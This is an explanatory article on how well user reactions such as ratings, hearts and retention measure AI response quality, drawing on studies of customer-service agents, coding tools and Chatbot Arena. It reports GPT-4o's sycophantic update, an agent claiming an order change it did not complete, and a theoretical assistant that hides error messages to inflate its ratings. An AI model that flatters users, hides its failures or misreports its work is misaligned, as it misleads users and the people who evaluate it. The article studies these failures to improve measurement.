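# User reactions as a measure of AI response quality

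## What user reactions are and what they are supposed to measure

A user reaction is anything a person does after an AI system responds that the system's operator records as a sign of the response's quality. The person may press a thumbs-up button, thank the assistant, rephrase the request, close the window or come back the next day. Companies that run chatbots use these reactions to compare versions of a model, decide which version to release and train new ones. In each case the reaction is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. Its usefulness depends on its validity, which is how closely it tracks what it stands in for.

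### The reactions in use

Some reactions are explicit ratings, meaning deliberate judgments by the user. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Meta's chatbot lets users press and hold a message to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. A customer-support chat may end with a request for a score from 1 to 5. Customers left a score on 5.55% of the 70,450 such chats that Potteiger (2026) studied in *What sentiment analysis can't see*.

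Users also give an explicit rating when they see two responses to the same request and pick one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists these side-by-side preferences among the metrics of the company's A/B tests, in which the company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave.

Other reactions are implicit signals, which AI developers infer from behaviour that the user did not mean as a rating. The most informative is the user's next message. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million messages sent to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. One rule counted a response as good if the user's next message had at least five words and a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, labelled it positive.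 *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applied the same idea to software developers' follow-up prompts. On a small sample, the sentiment of the prompts agreed with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings the developers had given.

The same log entry records whether a user continued or abandoned a conversation. Pang and colleagues also tried a rule that counted a response as good if the user replied at all and bad if the user quit, on the intuition that people walk away from poor conversations. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It counts a user who leaves after doing what they came for as a success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The log entry looks the same whether the user left satisfied or gave up. An interpretation that suits one product also may not suit another. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*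 (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that search engines show with their results, and found that two fixed rules for interpreting user behaviour predicted satisfaction less well than a method built for that setting.

The last reaction is returning. OpenAI watches whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Han and colleagues measured retention, the share of users who are still active some time after first use, with a window of days 8 to 14.

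Developers want these signals because they are cheap and plentiful and come from the product's users. Paid annotators, by contrast, follow guidelines that users may not agree with. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one message in a thousand drew a heart, as at Meta, users would still give about 2.5 million hearts a day.

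### Four meanings of quality

Operators read all of these reactions as evidence of quality, a word that covers at least four things.

- Correctness is whether what the response says is true or its solution works, by a check that does not depend on the user's opinion.
- Task success is whether the user achieved their goal, again by an external check.
- User benefit is whether the user ends up better off, including effects that appear after the conversation.
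- Expert judgment is what a qualified person makes of the response, such as a doctor who reads a piece of health advice.

A response can be correct and still leave the task undone, as when instructions for claiming a refund are accurate but the refund does not arrive. The way a conversation ends does not reliably show whether the task was done either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) generated 9,000 hotel and restaurant dialogues in which language models played both customer and assistant. They counted a dialogue as complete when the customer closed with a set phrase of thanks, and as successful only when the final reservation had the right details. About 90% were complete and 85% successful, and a dialogue could end in thanks with no reservation made. Because these customers were programs with a scripted goodbye, the size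 of the gap cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with real customers. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found a related problem with real customers. A model that estimated their satisfaction from transcripts overestimated it when the exchange was fluent and courteous but the task was unfinished.

User reactions can also differ from expert judgments. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines advice for people who are harassed or monitored through their devices and accounts. Participants rated how confident they felt about following the advice and how hard it was to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between responses that experts judged perfect and those they judged imperfect, though a larger study might find a difference. Users do notice some errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026),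 people were more satisfied with genuine answers than with hallucinated (made-up) ones in all five conditions of the experiment.

An episode at OpenAI shows that several of these meanings can conflict. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own account, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The new model turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release, and later took the view that the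 model users had approved of was not good for them.

### From the response to the recorded signal

Several steps separate the quality of a response from a figure on a developer's dashboard, and each can introduce error.

1. The system gives a response, which is correct or not and useful or not.
2. The user sees some of what matters. A traveller can read that the assistant has changed a flight, but cannot see the airline's booking record.
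3. The user comes to feel some way about the response. Potteiger, drawing on the psychology of surveys, notes that an overall verdict leans heavily on momentary mood and on how an experience ended.
4. The user reacts or, far more often, does nothing.
5. The operator's software turns the reaction into a record. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a contented user who stayed silent and an annoyed one produced the same label. Another of the rules that Pang and colleagues tried treated a long next message as praise, and they concede that it may be a tirade.
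6. The developer uses the record to compare models, to approve a release or to train.

One customer in the support data shows how much depends on the fifth step. The customer wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the chat 1, calling it "too convoluted". Software that analyzes tone would detect no problem in this conversation, while software that records the score would count it as a failure.

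### How to test whether a reaction tracks quality

To test a reaction against correctness, a researcher needs responses for which both are known. The share of approved responses that are wrong means little unless it is compared with the base rate, which is the share of all responses that are wrong.

Take 100 answers of which 70 are correct. Suppose users approve 60 of the 70 correct ones and 24 of the 30 wrong ones.

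| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Not approved | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 84 approved answers, 24 (28.6%) are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. Knowing that a user approved an answer therefore lowers the chance that it is wrong by less than 1.5 percentage points. The 84% approval rate looks good but gives almost no information about correctness. If 95 answers were correct instead of 70, and users approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the approval rate would rise only to about 85%.

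Two other statistics each express the same relation in one number. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. In the example, the correlation between approval and correctness is 0.07 and the AUC is 0.53.

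Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 transcripts in which AI agents handled retail and airline requests from a simulated customer. Checks based mainly on the shop's or airline's database determined whether each task had succeeded. The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfying, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150. Satisfaction therefore did not predict whether a task had succeeded or failed (the AUC was 0.44, where 0.5 is chance). The raters were onlookers with no refund or flight at stake, and 40 conversations is a small sample, so the result needs support from other evidence before anyone extends it to customers in general.

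Base rates can flatter a measure as well. In Potteiger's data only 9% of the scores were low (3 or less), so a rule that calls every customer happy is right 91% of the time. A language model that estimated satisfaction from the text was also right 91% of the time. It was still worth something: about half of the conversations it flagged as unhappy had low scores, against that base rate of 9%. (Potteiger works for the company whose software did the annotation.)

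A weak correlation may mean that a reaction measures something other than quality, or that it is too noisy to measure anything. Researchers can check for noise by having several people rate the same response. If their scores correlate at *r*, and their errors are independent, a single person's score cannot correlate with any other quantity above the square root of *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.25, that correlation can be at most 0.5. Agreement about satisfaction can be low. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked pairs of annotators which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. The two annotators agreed 47.4% of the time, and the study's agreement statistic implies that they would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance.

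High agreement among raters removes the cap but does not guarantee that their ratings measure what they are meant to. The three raters of Bodhwani and colleagues agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect), so noise does not explain why their satisfaction ratings failed to track success. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) had three annotators rate transcripts of people using an assistant for recipes and repairs, judging from the user's point of view. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.70 with each other but at 0.24 with the users' own scores, so the annotators were mostly agreeing on something other than what the users had felt.

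A signal may rank whole systems well and still fail on single responses, partly because averaging over thousands of conversations reduces noise. The signal may also track differences between systems but not between one system's answers. For example, system A might be correct 80% of the time and system B 60%, while users approve 85% of A's answers and 75% of B's, whether or not the answers are correct. Approval correctly ranks A above B, but it doesn't help identify which of either system's answers are correct.

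*GAUGE* used a language model to score how satisfying conversations with 25 agent configurations felt, without showing it the agent's actions or the customer's task. On single transcripts, this score had an AUC of 0.49, roughly chance level. Yet the agents' published average scores ranked them in much the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The agents ranged from very small models to some of the strongest available, and the stronger ones were generally also more pleasant to deal with. Among pairs whose success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the less successful agent had the higher satisfaction score about 30% of the time. Developers choosing between two candidate releases will often be comparing agents this close in success rate.

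A score that predicts user reactions well across systems may still be a poor measure of other qualities, such as factual accuracy. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses would receive a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users later gave. But they report that the model appeared to be poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones.

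## Whether approved answers are correct: checks against outcomes and experts

Users can rate only what they notice, and they often don't check the evidence that would show whether an answer is right. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to search the web reads its summary, but usually not the pages behind it. Researchers have tested whether users can still judge correctness from what they do see, by comparing ratings with database records, test results, working times and expert verdicts.

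### What a rating rewards when part of the work is hidden

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when people rate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the responses that people prefer. Earlier theory assumed that the person saw everything. In that case, developers can work out from enough comparisons between pairs of responses how much the person values each outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

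Lang and colleagues put the person's beliefs in place of the outcome. Let *G* be the true value to the user of a sequence of events. The user sees only an observation, such as a log file, and considers the various sequences that could have produced it. The apparent value of the observation is the average of *G* over those sequences, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. When the user compares observations *a* and *b*,

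P(user prefers *a*) = σ(β × [apparent value of *a* − apparent value of *b*])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the user picks the option that looks better. True value affects these choices only through the user's beliefs. A developer who trains on the choices as if the user had seen everything therefore teaches the model to maximize apparent value.

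Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that has to install a software package. With invented values for the outcomes, a working installation is worth 10 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A failure whose error message the assistant has suppressed is worth −6, because the user must find the fault without it. The installation works half the time, and the log then shows a success message whether or not the assistant suppresses error messages. After a suppressed failure, the log contains nothing about the package, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

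Suppose the user sees no mention of the package and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try. The apparent value of the silence is then 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

| Assistant's behaviour | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | (10 − 6) / 2 = 2.0 | (10 − 0.6) / 2 = 4.7 |

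Hiding errors leaves the user worse off but scores nearly twice as well. It scores better unless the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define overestimation error as apparent value minus true value, or zero if the difference is negative. A model shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best behaviour. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.7. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, since training favours whatever scores better.

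A suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose a second package always installs correctly and by default leaves no trace in the log, an outcome worth 10 to the user. The assistant can also print a long record of the installation, but the user would rather not read it, so the value drops to 8. If the user thinks silence is as likely to mean "skipped" as "installed", silence seems worth only 5, and the assistant gets a better rating by printing the record. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for cases like this, where the model makes the user underestimate it less but reduces the true value to the user.

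They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever the behaviour that looks best to users is not the best, and the behaviour that is best looks worse to them. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. If a model's apparent value rises while its true value falls, users must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less than before.

The theory does not show how often real users misjudge an answer. It assumes one person with fixed values who chooses almost rationally, and the experiments that support it use simulated people in very small worlds. It also has an exception: if the user knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value. Such a user could still be wrong about any single response, so their ratings could be used to compare whole systems correctly without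 identifying which answers were good.

Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure an exact description of the simulated user's beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, but developers don't have such a description of real users. Even an exact description can leave gaps. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds having them turned off.

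### Customer-service ratings and the records behind them

Bodhwani and colleagues, who work at Amazon, measured what happens when raters cannot see the deciding fact. Their three raters read only the messages between agent and customer, and not the records that settled whether the task had succeeded. The near-identical failure rates among satisfying conversations and among all conversations come from these counts:

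| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfying (5 or more out of 7) | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Rated lower | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

The raters were satisfied with 26.6% of the successes and 26.7% of the failures. Only 40 conversations satisfied them, so the true failure rate among such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. Satisfaction could therefore be modestly related to success in either direction, but the data rule out a relation strong enough for a company to rely on satisfaction instead of checking the database.

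In one of these conversations, the messages gave no sign that the agent had failed. A customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck polyester shirt. The agent verified his identity, listed the options and reported that it had completed both modifications. Twelve of its thirteen actions in the shop's system were correct, but it left one pending order unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

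Bodhwani and colleagues asked the raters to rate the feeling of being served, and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The experiment therefore tests only whether a pleasant impression tracks success. People who were trying to judge success might have done better. The raters also scored how helpful the agent seemed, which is closer to judging success, but this score did no better, and 63.3% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores had failed. Scores for respect, clarity and willingness to return were just as weakly related to success. All five scores rose and fell together, so they amount to one general impression rather than five independent tests.

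The raters did react to failures that they could see. Bodhwani and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, some of them deliberately impaired. Three of the impaired versions had such a low limit on message length that their output broke off partway. Their task completion rates ranged from almost zero to 20%, and the panel's average ratings for them were between 2.7 and 3.1. A fourth could write complete messages but had to stop after six steps, before it could make the change the customer wanted. It completed no tasks and averaged 4.64. The standard version completed 67% of its tasks and averaged 4.15. Each average rests on few transcripts, so the fourth version's small lead over the standard one may be chance. The difference among the impaired versions is larger and fits the theory that raters penalized messages that were cut off but didn't notice when the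 task was left undone.

A judge with more information did better. Bodhwani and colleagues gave a language model the full transcript, including the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the shop's system, and asked it to score the agent as an operations supervisor would. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 20.0% of those it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of the whole set. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the judge that saw only the messages and scored how the conversation felt. Its advantage was smaller on the 150 conversations that the human panel read, where 30 of the 63 it approved (47.6%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150.

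The improvement may not be due entirely to the extra evidence, because the two judges also answered different questions. One was told to put policy and task resolution first, while the other was told to ignore both. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to ask the same question with and without the extra evidence. A judge with access to the record also may not use it, as when the informed judge gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

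In a further experiment in *GAUGE*, satisfaction gave some information about whether tasks had succeeded. To check that the result did not depend on one artificial customer, Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer with one from another company, using the 12 configurations and only the retail tasks. With the original customer, 68% of all tasks failed, compared with 52.9% of those that the feeling-based judge found satisfying. With the replacement, the figures were 79% and 69.8%. Bodhwani and colleagues stress that the failure rates among satisfying tasks are far above the 20% they would tolerate, but both are also below the overall rates. Satisfaction was probably informative here because this set contained many agents with visibly broken messages.

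The same group looked for the pattern in 50 mathematics tutoring conversations that human users had rated and human graders had marked for correctness. Users gave 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and graders marked 12 of those (38.7%) wrong. In one that the user rated 10 out of 10, the problem involved 11 players who each pass the ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330.

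Bodhwani and colleagues do not report what share of all the tutoring conversations were wrong, which makes the 38.7% hard to interpret. Of the 31 highly rated conversations, 12 were wrong. Depending on how many of the 19 conversations not rated highly were also wrong, the overall share could be anywhere from 24% to 62%. High ratings would be associated with more errors than average if the share is near the low end of that range, and with considerably fewer if it is near the high end. The result does show that users can be very happy with wrong mathematics, even when the evidence of the error is on the screen.

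The customer-service findings may not fully extend to real customers, because the study relied on simulated customers and onlookers. The researchers also chose the 150 conversations to cover different conditions, so the failure rate among them cannot be used to estimate failure rates in real shops. A real customer may also discover the truth when the wrong shirt arrives, but a company that asks for a score at the end of the chat will have recorded the score by then.

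### People judging help with their own work

Programmers seem better placed than onlookers to judge AI answers, because they know what they are trying to build and can run the code. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 243 programmers, mostly students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as possible, either alone or with one of seven language models. Some models suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked, and the system recorded how long it took.

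The researchers compared these outcomes with how often programmers accepted a suggestion and how often they copied code from the chat, two reactions that coding tools routinely collect. Both tracked how helpful the programmers thought the model was, but not reliably how well the programmers performed. By contrast, models with higher scores on standard coding benchmarks tended to make programmers more productive, although the productivity gains were not proportional to the differences in score.

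Programmers decide whether to accept a suggestion moments after the code appears. They may then spend ten minutes finding its bug, or delete it and start again, but it stays in the log as accepted. Each person in the experiment worked with at most one model, so differences between programmers make the models harder to compare. The models (versions of Code Llama and GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4o) are also several generations old, but acceptance has the same weakness as a measure with newer models, because programmers still accept code before they debug it.

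Experienced developers made a larger misjudgment when they estimated AI's overall effect on their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

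The measure of interest was the percentage change in working time:

*S* = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 96.

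Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the working times that developers reported for each task, so poor timekeeping alone does not explain the developers' misjudgment. The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Randomization supplied that comparison, but memory apparently did not. Unlike an unseen database entry, this information would be missing even from a complete recording of the work, because the user's benefit depends on something that never happened. Expertise did not help much either. Economists forecast a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning experts a 38% reduction, both further from the result than the developers' own forecasts.

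The trial is limited evidence about ratings because the developers gave one overall estimate at the end instead of rating each response. Individual responses may have been correct and still taken more time than they saved. The sample was also small, and unusual in that the projects were large and mature and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not hold in other settings or with later models.

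Later evidence suggests that it does not. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. According to a progress report by METR (2026), the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back some of their work. Developers who expect AI to help them a lot have good reason to avoid random assignment, which could require them to work without it.

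The follow-up therefore changes the finding about speed, but developers' ability to judge their own speedup remains in doubt. METR notes that some developers claim very high speedups, and considers such estimates quite unreliable. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median reported speedup was threefold, meaning that a task would take a third of the time. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the gap between their results does not directly measure how far respondents misjudged their speedup. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, people's reports of how much AI helps depend partly on whether they have heard that such reports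 tend to be too high.

### Factual accuracy and expert verdicts

Many conversations have no database or test to consult, so researchers have to check the statements in the answer. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) collected 223 conversations in which professional annotators asked an assistant about Microsoft's cloud service and then scored their own satisfaction from 1 to 4. An automatic tool, FActScore, estimated the percentage of the assistant's sentences that were factually correct by checking them against about 23,000 web pages. This percentage correlated with satisfaction at 0.22. In another set of conversations, where the users were simulated and other people gave the ratings, the correlation was 0.20.

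A correlation of 0.22 means that factual precision accounts for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. This is weak, but it may understate the relation between satisfaction and correctness. The tool makes mistakes, which lower any correlation. It also gives every sentence the same weight, although one wrong command can ruin an otherwise accurate answer, and an answer can be accurate throughout without addressing the question. The annotators' own ratings of eight more specific qualities, including naturalness, sources and conciseness, predicted satisfaction far better, with a correlation of about 0.63, partly because the same person supplied both sets of scores.

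The users in Hashemi and colleagues' study held the conversations themselves, which removes one objection to the customer-service panel. But they were working as annotators and had no real fault to fix. An administrator with a broken server would try the advice and might give a very different score an hour later.

Early ratings of health advice are especially hard to interpret. A patient can tell whether an explanation is clear and addresses the symptoms they mentioned, but it usually takes a clinician to tell whether it overlooks a dangerous cause or recommends a dose that conflicts with another medicine. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since many complaints improve despite bad advice and some worsen despite good advice. Like the developers in METR's trial, the patient never sees what would have happened otherwise.

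The same pattern appears in a study of advice for victims of technology-facilitated abuse. Participants rated their own confidence and experts rated the quality of the advice, so the two groups were not answering the same question. The consequence for a developer is still much the same, because the confidence ratings did not identify the responses that the experts had faulted.

### When users can judge

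People can be good judges of correctness when they have the knowledge and the time to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 university students a set of 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students had passed a screening test and could earn more by being accurate. They had up to four minutes for each answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. When they saw only the problem and the final answer, they judged its correctness accurately 83.6% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who approved every answer.

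Approval at that level of accuracy would be a useful signal. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and users correctly judge 83.6% of both the right and the wrong answers. They would approve about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 8% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. Ordinary users rarely work under conditions close to these. They often ask because they do not know the answer, and nobody pays them to look for mistakes before they rate it.

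Seeing the model's reasoning did not appear to help the students. They were right 80.9% of the time with it, slightly less than without it. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference is too small to show that explanations hurt. Language models acting as raters did benefit when they had to answer at once. Their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning, but they reached 85.0% without it when they could work through the problem themselves. Explanations therefore seem to help mainly readers who have not worked through the problem, so they might help lay users. But the experiment included no lay users, and a model's response to an explanation is only a rough guide to a person's.

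Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of how well explanations help readers detect errors. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. They then average the rater's accuracy with the explanation across the four groups. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because each group counts equally, a rater cannot score well just by approving the output of a model that is usually right.

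By this measure, the most accurate of the seven models tended to give some of the least useful explanations, and the drop was concentrated in their wrong answers. Training on preferences also made some errors harder to detect. These results come from language-model raters, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students'. If the results hold for people, approval may become less informative as models improve, because the remaining errors come with more persuasive reasoning.

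Adding information that the original answer left out consistently helped, but rewriting explanations in a simpler or more professional style did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with several alternative attempts and point out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

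Knowing the field is enough to judge a response only when that knowledge can settle the question. The students could work out whether a solution was right. The open-source developers knew their projects well but still misjudged whether AI had saved them time, because they lacked the comparison needed to tell. Visible results also settle only some questions. Running a test immediately shows a programmer whether the code passes it, but not whether the code will be easy to maintain next year.

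Operators can often let users see the result before asking them for a rating. A shop could display the updated order next to the rating request, or send the request after the parcel has arrived. For the T-shirt customer, a list of his pending orders would have been enough. Where users can't see the result before rating, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with fewer expensive evaluations by people who see everything.

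## Confidence, length and citations

When users cannot check an answer, they judge it by features that usually accompany good answers. They may trust it more if it sounds sure, goes into detail or cites sources. This works as long as the feature is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a model sounds sure in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of the 68 answers that sound sure, 56 (82%) are correct, so the model's tone helps users. If it also sounded sure in 80% of its wrong answers, only 70% of the sure-sounding answers would be correct, the same share as among all its answers, and its tone would not help.

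### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the task.

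| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they should have caught more errors than an ordinary user would. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so the authoritative answers may not really have contained more errors than the others. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the gap between what the researchers and the crowdworkers found was about four times as wide for authoritative answers as for cautious ones.

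Answers with more confident wording also got higher ratings. Other crowdworkers' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. Hosking and colleagues point out that people could perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of models' explanations while keeping the answers the same. The 301 participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that a model had answered a multiple-choice or trivia question correctly. With ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers little better than chance (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities for their answers did so better (AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78), so the models had useful information about which answers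 were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, participants saw a long explanation, a short one or none, with the opening "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers spread these combinations evenly over the questions, so neither tone nor length was related to whether an answer was correct. Participants still gave higher probabilities when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

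Confident wording became useful when it matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two agreed, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In those cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Rating an answer requires less of users, who only have to recognize that it is doubtful.

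These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but people still seem to respond to confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models*, a 2025 study covering several languages, reached the conclusion in its title. Whether the wording is more informative now depends on how newer models express doubt, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers and hedged little. In one experiment, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a user may most need to know how certain the answer is.

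*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. Users normally see answers that appear as the model's own.

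Honest hedging does not necessarily lower ratings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, but those models had been instructed to sound uncertain about everything, so their caution did not help readers find the doubtful parts.

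### How votes become scores, and what style control changes

The largest body of evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. To turn these votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength *s*:

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

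Here σ is the logistic function, as before. Two equally strong models each win half the votes, and the stronger model's share grows as the difference in strength increases. The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

A model can gain strength in this calculation by being right more often or by writing in a style that voters like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the group that ran the site, tried to separate the two by adding terms for style:

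P(A beats B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

The four *z* terms describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalized so that the four effects can be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so an extra 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Each γ shows how strongly voters favour the corresponding feature, and the calculation estimates the γs together with the strengths.

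Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. Lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) had little effect after controlling for length. A length coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale wins about 56% of the votes.

Suppose models A and B each win half of their votes against each other, but A's answers are always one unit longer. Without style terms, the two have equal strength. With the length term, *s*_A − *s*_B + 0.249 = 0, so A's strength is 0.249 lower than B's. If A's answers were as long as B's, its predicted share of the votes would be only about 44%.

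Something like this happened to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. In August 2024 it shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which surprised many people who considered Claude much more capable.

| Features controlled | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6th | 6th |
| Length | 8th | 5th |
| Formatting | 11th | 4th |
| Both | 11th | 4th |

Another small model, Grok-2-mini, fell from 6th to 18th. The top two models kept their places, so style explains only some of the ranking.

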